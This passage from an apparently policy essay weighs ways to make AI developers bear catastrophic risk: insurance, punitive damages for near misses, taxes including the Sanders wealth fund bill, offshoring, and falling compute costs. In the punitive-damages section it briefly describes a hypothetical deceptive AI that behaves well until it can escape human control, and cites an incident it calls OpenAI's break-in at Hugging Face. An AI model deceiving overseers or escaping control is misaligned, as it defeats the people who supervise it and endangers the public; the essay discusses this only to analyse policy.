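In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to do so yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The *Financial Times* had also reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. By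 comparison, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

A few insurers now sell policies written for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from chatbots that perform badly. Trout and colleagues describe such policies as early and inconsistent. They think that if insurers share data and set common standards, customers could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 for everyday losses such as leaked data and improper refunds. Trout's employer sells this kind of insurance.

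Catastrophes are much harder to insure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses criteria including whether losses are random, whether insurers can estimate their probability and size, and whether there is a limit to how large they can be. An AI catastrophe does badly on at least the last two. Many claims could also arrive at once, because three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. By Trout's 2025 figures, all American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion to pay unexpected claims. The disaster in the example would use up nearly all of it.

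Insurers may also overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed it adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Until insurers can price AI risk, excluding it from policies at least leaves it with the companies that take it.

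### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that developers should pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would award punitive damages on top of compensation. In Noema he gives the example of an AI system that behaves badly while running a drug trial. The developer can compensate the people it hurts, but this doesn't cover the risk that a more cunning system would have behaved well until it could escape human control.

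In the running example, ordinary damages leave $950 million of expected harm unpaid each year. If the developer has a 10% chance of a near miss each year, punitive damages of $9.5 billion per near miss would make up the difference. If the chance is 1%, the damages would have to be $95 billion, which is more than the company owns. Weil would therefore also require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him.

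OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face could be a test case. The damage was presumably small compared with what similar models might do to a power grid, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of that larger harm, and expert witnesses would disagree widely about it.

One objection is that developers would learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the large risk. Weil accepts this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a LessWrong post. He would set the highest damages where the precautions that prevent the small harm would also prevent the large one. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he also concedes that his method works poorly for catastrophes that come without warning, and that courts could not sensibly make a leading developer pay for harm done by rivals rushing to catch up.

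American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. On that basis, a $10 million injury would usually support less than $100 million in punitive damages, about a hundredth of the amount required in the example. Congress could create a fine instead, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

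Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. His approach would work best for a wealthy developer whose systems often fail in small ways before they cause serious harm, but would do little about a laboratory whose first accident releases a virus.

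### Taxes and the Sanders wealth fund

A government can tax risk every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the example, a tax of $950 million a year would make the developer bear the full cost of the expected harm. Officials would have to estimate the 0.1% chance themselves and lower the tax when a developer became safer.

On 18 June 2026, Senator Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to give the public half of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require these companies to pay an excise tax in new shares until the Treasury held 50% of every class. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million.

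The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* predicts that the tax would reach well beyond the leading developers. Because the tax is based on receipts rather than danger, a maker of warehouse robots above the threshold would have to give up half its shares. A laboratory that trained a dangerous model would be exempt if it sold nothing.

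The bill would make a company give the Treasury one share for every new share it sold to investors or gave to staff, so the tax would go beyond the one-time transfer that the Hoover Institution describes. That transfer alone would mainly share out the returns on investments that people had already made.

Suppose the Treasury owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is now worth $110 billion. The Treasury's half is worth $55 billion and the new investors' shares are worth $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, down from $50 billion. Those owners would break even only if the data centre were worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

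The tax would therefore slow investment paid for with new shares. It would not apply to loans or to spending out of profits, so companies would probably borrow more. Victims of a disaster would then compete with more lenders for the company's assets. Investors in a start-up would also expect to lose half their stake once the start-up passed $200 million in receipts.

Sanders wants the public to have votes as well as money. According to Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026), he argues that voting shares would let the government steer companies and that everyone whose work trained the models deserves payment. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose board members, who could put public safety ahead of profit. At Anthropic, the founders' share of votes on general matters would apparently fall from 50.1% to about 25%.

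Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* predicts that owning shares in AI companies would instead influence the government. Norway's wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and the article argues that this has slowed the Norwegian government's action on the climate. Sanders's bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion if the fund is worth $7 trillion. Politicians who had promised that money to voters would have a strong reason to oppose a slowdown. The bill also bars payments that require selling shares, so the cash would have to come mostly from dividends, which unprofitable companies seldom pay.

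R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that it is strange for Sanders to expect $7 trillion from an industry whose new data centres he also wants to halt. But Fortune (2026) reports a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans favoured transferring half of the companies' stock to a sovereign wealth fund. The bill faces the same January 2027 deadline as his proposed ban.

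### Harm that nobody could pay for

Lawsuits against shareholders, directors or lenders require a court, a defendant who can pay and a claimant to compensate. None of these would exist after human extinction, and insurance policies and compensation funds would be worthless. The threat of being sued over such a disaster would therefore not deter a funder who expected to die in it.

Insurance premiums, taxes and punitive damages for near misses could still affect behaviour, because companies would pay them before a disaster. Trout suggests the government could charge developers premiums for risks that no private insurer can cover and spend the money on safety. He accepts that, for the risk of extinction, these premiums would really be a tax.

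The size of the tax would depend heavily on the estimated risk. At $10 million per life, the American valuation that Jones used, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80,000 trillion, and a 0.1% yearly chance of killing everyone would justify a tax of $80 trillion a year. No developer could pay that, so the tax would amount to a ban. If the chance were one in a million, the tax would be $80 billion a year, still about twice OpenAI's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Officials who set the tax would in effect decide whether the research could continue.

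## Whether limits would reduce the danger or move the work

A country that banned or heavily taxed a dangerous line of research might not end it. Funders might move the work abroad, a government might take it over, or a rich company might pay for it out of its own earnings. Funders could also wait until the work became so cheap that the law no longer covered it. Opponents of limits expect at least one of these outcomes, and some think the work would end up with less careful people.

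### Moving the work abroad

ITIF argues that an American ban on superintelligence would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks. The argument depends on whether Chinese developers could take the lead, and estimates of how far behind they are vary widely.

Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence concluded in October 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. He relied on a single set of tests, LiveBench. A broader index showed a much larger gap in late November, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. In July, British and American government testing institutes found an even larger gap in hacking skills, according to The Decoder's *Kimi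 K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | Best American result | Best Chinese result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles | 83.4 | 81.1 | The Straits Times |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 65 | 47 | Tom's Hardware |
| Turning known software flaws into attacks | 76.2% (average of leading models) | 32.2% | The Decoder |
| Simulated attack on a company's network, in 32 steps | 28.5 steps (average of leading models) | 17 steps | The Decoder |

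The LiveBench gap may look small partly because both models do well on most questions. The hacking tests are harder and closer to the dangers that limits are meant to prevent, though they cover only one field. In *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the best openly available model six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity.

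Amodei wrote in September that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If that lead is six to nine months, a two-year halt in the United States would put Chinese developers more than a year ahead, provided they kept up their present speed. They might not, because many people in the industry think they depend heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Several of the Chinese companies deny this. If they do depend on it, their progress would slow once there were no newer American models to copy.

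Chinese developers also have much less money. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that Chinese companies will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and puts China's effort at 15 to 20% of the scale of America's. A Chinese research team gets about 26% by including the cost of training and running models. It estimates $220 billion for China and $840 billion for the United States, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026).

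The difference between China and the United States is largest in private investment, which was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that his company can't afford to train the largest models. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects China's shortage of money to matter more in the long run than its shortage of chips.

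That shortage could ease quickly. Four Chinese start-ups raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, roughly 20 times what they raised in all of 2025, according to World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that shares in two of the four, MiniMax and Zhipu, have since fallen to about a tenth of their peak. An American ban might renew investors' interest by removing the start-ups' strongest competitors.

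In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans exaggerate China's advantages. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to allow a slowdown, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead would be enough, fear of China would rule out every limit. But Qian thinks the researchers stay for the computing power, the salaries and the chance to work at the frontier. A ban would take away much of that, so the figures on researchers are weak evidence of what would happen under one.

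The work could also move to another country, as some stem cell research did. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist, left San Francisco for Cambridge in 2001 because Britain's rules were more welcoming. A frontier AI developer would find it harder to leave. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A replacement data centre also takes years to build. Congress could also stop Americans from paying for the same work abroad, as rules already do for some Chinese AI companies.

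An agreement with China would answer much of the objection that limits would move the work elsewhere. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

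Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. But Trump told a regional summit during the same visit that he opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Nothing the two governments have announced limits what either country may build or who may pay for it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

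### Replacing private money with state money

A government can shut private investors out of a technology and still make it more dangerous. In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on nuclear materials and reactors, which lasted until 1954. Between 1946 and 1953, the American stockpile grew from about nine warheads to more than a thousand.

Governments can also hide what they fund. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a maker of civilian medicines. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. A private company would have struggled to keep such a secret for so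 long.

Governments would find it harder to replace private money in AI because the sums are so large. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, while the American defence budget is roughly $1 trillion. However, a government doesn't have to replace the whole industry. Anthropic's expected computing bill for the year to September 2027 is about 7% of the defence budget, so the Pentagon could afford one project of that size if Congress agreed.

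The Chinese government has less to spend on such a project than its reputation suggests. The national AI fund it set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan to invest over several years, which is 6% of what Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. But Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu now rely more on loans and bonds, and the state owns China's largest banks. A limit on private investment would be hard to apply in China because private and state money are so difficult to tell apart.

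Some AI developers in the United States already receive both private and military money. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If Congress limited private funding and exempted the military, a developer could offer the same research to the Pentagon, and the results might be classified. Outsiders would probably notice the data center and its electricity use, but not what the computers inside were doing.

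These examples show that governments can take over dangerous work, but they don't show that a limit on private money would make them do so. The nuclear and Soviet programmes grew out of military rivalry and would have existed anyway. A law that covered both public and private projects would stop a country's own government from taking over the work, but it wouldn't bind a rival government. The rival would have to accept the same rule and let inspectors check that it was complying.

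### Companies that need no investors

Limits on investment would affect the richest technology companies more today than a few years ago. Google's spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Tencent's did so by 69 billion yuan, according to City News Service. JPMorgan expects the world's largest AI companies to issue $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026.

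The four largest American spenders would survive without new money. In the first nine months of 2026, their operations brought in slightly more than their capital spending. If a law had barred them from borrowing or selling shares, they could have kept building at nearly the same pace by cutting dividends and share buybacks. OpenAI, which spends more than it earns, would eventually have run out of cash. A limit on investment alone would therefore slow the growth of the largest companies and shut out most of their challengers.

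A struggling developer could also sell itself to a company that needs no investors and would pay for the research out of its own budget. Google bought the British developer DeepMind in 2014, and xAI is now part of SpaceX. Lawmakers could treat the purchase of a developer as an investment that needs approval, but this rule would not cover a company that started its own AI team.

Even rules that apply equally to everyone can favour large companies. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites when the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. Within a week the sites had dropped 15% of their outside technology suppliers, mostly smaller ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated and Google's relative position improved. A limit on investment would favour incumbents even more, because it would barely restrict a company that could fund its work from profits.

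The objection that limits would favour incumbents is strong on competition grounds but weaker on safety grounds, because fewer developers would mean fewer teams racing each other. An incumbent with no challengers could slow down, though it would also face less pressure from customers who wanted a safer product. Supporters of limits can avoid most of the problem by applying them to the research itself, so that Alphabet needs the same permission as a start-up.

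### Waiting for costs to fall

A rule that covers only expensive projects will gradually stop covering any given capability, because AI developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. If a capability costs *C* today and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will reach the rule's threshold *T* after ln(*C*/*T*) ÷ ln(*r*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

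If a rule covers only projects above $100 million, it will no longer cover a capability that costs $10 billion today once that cost falls a hundredfold. This would take about 4.2 years if the cost fell threefold each year (ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or 4.6 ÷ 1.1), and about 2.6 years if it fell sixfold each year.

Nobody knows the true yearly rate of improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put it between twofold and sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. For the models that use computing most efficiently, its central estimate is ninefold, with a range from threefold to fortyfold.

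*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain from better algorithms depends on the size of the model. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, an average of about 2.7-fold a year. For very small models, the gain over the same period may have been only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Years until the rule stops catching the capability |
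|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, very small models | 15.4 |
| 2-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | Within the *International AI Safety Report 2026* range | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 2.6 |
| 9-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | 2.1 |
| 50-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, high end | 1.2 |

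The table assumes that the price of computing stays the same and that the total cost falls in line with the computing needed. Cheaper chips would shorten the times. If chips also improved 32-fold over ten years, the long-run trend known as Moore's law, the 4.2 years would shrink to 3.2. Salaries and specialised data might not get cheaper, which would lengthen the times.

The improvement may not be steady either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to one design change, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. A limit might therefore last for many years or fail within months, depending on how soon the next such change comes after it is set.

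A limit could also slow the fall in costs. Some improvements help only in large models, so developers who couldn't run large experiments might take longer to find them. This effect would be weaker if developers abroad kept running large experiments and publishing the results.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold as costs fell. If costs fell threefold each year, a $100 million threshold would have to drop to about $1.2 million after four years, and it would then cover a great deal of harmless work. Lawmakers could avoid this by defining the covered work according to what the system can do, but they would again face the problem of testing a model before anyone has built it.

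A fixed threshold would still catch the leading developers, since the computing used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers below the threshold would only reach capabilities that the leaders had several years earlier. This delay is valuable if society can use the time to prepare, for example by repairing software before attackers have the tools to break into it. It is much less valuable if nobody can defend against the capability.

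Some people can avoid the cost of training by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers learned in training so that anyone can run or adapt them. In an Epoch AI test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A limit on funding for new models would not affect someone who downloads one that has already been released.

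### When governments have held back

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected dozens of cases in which governments or inventors delayed or abandoned a technology that once looked attractive. The cases include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. He thinks people underestimate how often this happens, because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace. But many of his cases had nothing to do with caution, and some projects ended because they cost too much or officials quarrelled.

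In one of his cases, he writes that for centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Fear of a law deterred investors even without inspectors or penalties.

Sweden is a good example of a country that could have built atomic bombs but chose not to. Its military researchers began studying them soon after 1945, and by the 1960s it had most of the knowledge and industry it needed. But women in the governing Social Democratic party campaigned against the bomb, the armed forces wanted the money for aircraft and other weapons, and Swedish leaders expected American help if the Soviet Union attacked. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Its restraint has lasted partly because international inspectors check its nuclear plants and because it could keep using nuclear power.

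Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, were easier to give up. The US Army tested them in Utah between 1949 and 1952, and the Soviet Union ran its own tests. Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter wrote in 2020 that both countries lost interest because the material was hard to make and handle, much of it decayed quickly, and other weapons worked better. The two governments later proposed a treaty against radiological weapons. It never came into force, but the restraint held because few armies wanted them.

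AI resembles the Swedish case more than the radiological one, since governments and companies badly want it. Sweden had another source of security and could keep the peaceful part of the technology. A government that gave up AGI would want similar assurances, such as inspections of its rivals and continued use of less powerful AI. Maas warns that AI lacks several features that helped restraint in the past. Developers earn money at every stage, many separate organisations own the technology, and the public is less averse to it than to nuclear or biological weapons. His cases show that restraint is possible, but few of them involved a private industry already investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

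### Whether a leaky limit is still worth having

American controls on advanced chips are a current example of a limit that causes delay even though people find ways around it. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres until the US government tightened the rules in November 2026. *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, has since fallen behind schedule, and that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, has warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

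The same controls encourage Chinese companies to find substitutes. Tencent may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers can't yet meet the demand, so the controls may work well for a few years and then lose much of their effect.

A delay has value only if people use the time and the work doesn't pass to someone more reckless. In a hypothetical example, a system built today has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and each year of safety research reduces that chance by a tenth. A three-year delay would lower it to 7.3%. But under the limit, the work might instead pass to a careless developer whose system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The limit would then reduce the overall danger only if the chance of this happening were below about 21%. If the other developer's system had a 12% chance of causing a disaster, that threshold would rise to about 58%.

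Better evidence on a few questions could change the balance:

| Question | Finding that would favour limits | Finding that would count against limits |
|---|---|---|
| Can foreign developers lead without American models to copy? | Chinese progress slows as American companies block distillation | Chinese models keep pace anyway |
| Would governments take over the work? | Rival governments accept the same limits and admit inspectors | Military projects grow as private ones shrink |
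| Would large companies carry on alone? | They cut back their research when they can't borrow | They keep training and buy the start-ups that run out of money |
| How quickly will costs fall? | Twofold a year or less, and more slowly when large experiments stop | Sixfold a year or more, with small laboratories making the advances |
| Does safety research use the extra time well? | Developers learn to detect hidden aims in existing models | Researchers can't make progress without newer models to study |

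### Why biology is different

Most of these arguments depend on the work being expensive, as AGI research is. A rule with a $100 million threshold would not have covered the $100,000 horsepox project. The average NIH research grant is worth more than half a million dollars a year, so a threshold low enough to cover that project would also cover most ordinary medical research. Virology is also easier to move than AGI research, since it requires a suitable laboratory but not a data centre.

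Making biological weapons takes skill as well as money. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, spent years in the 1990s trying to make them and failed, largely because its members lacked the skill. In biology, limits on materials and on who may do the work could therefore reduce the danger more than limits on funding.

A limit that stops only some of the work may also do more good in biology than in AGI research, at least against accidents. If 100 laboratories each have a 0.1% chance a year of starting a pandemic, the chance that at least one does so is 9.5%. A limit that stopped 80 of them would reduce that chance to 2%. With AGI, a single developer that carried on might be enough to cause the disaster the limit was meant to prevent.

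But if the 20 remaining laboratories moved to places with poor safety rules and became five times as dangerous, the yearly chance of a pandemic would return to 9.5%. A limit also gives less protection against deliberate attacks, because one published method could help an attacker anywhere.
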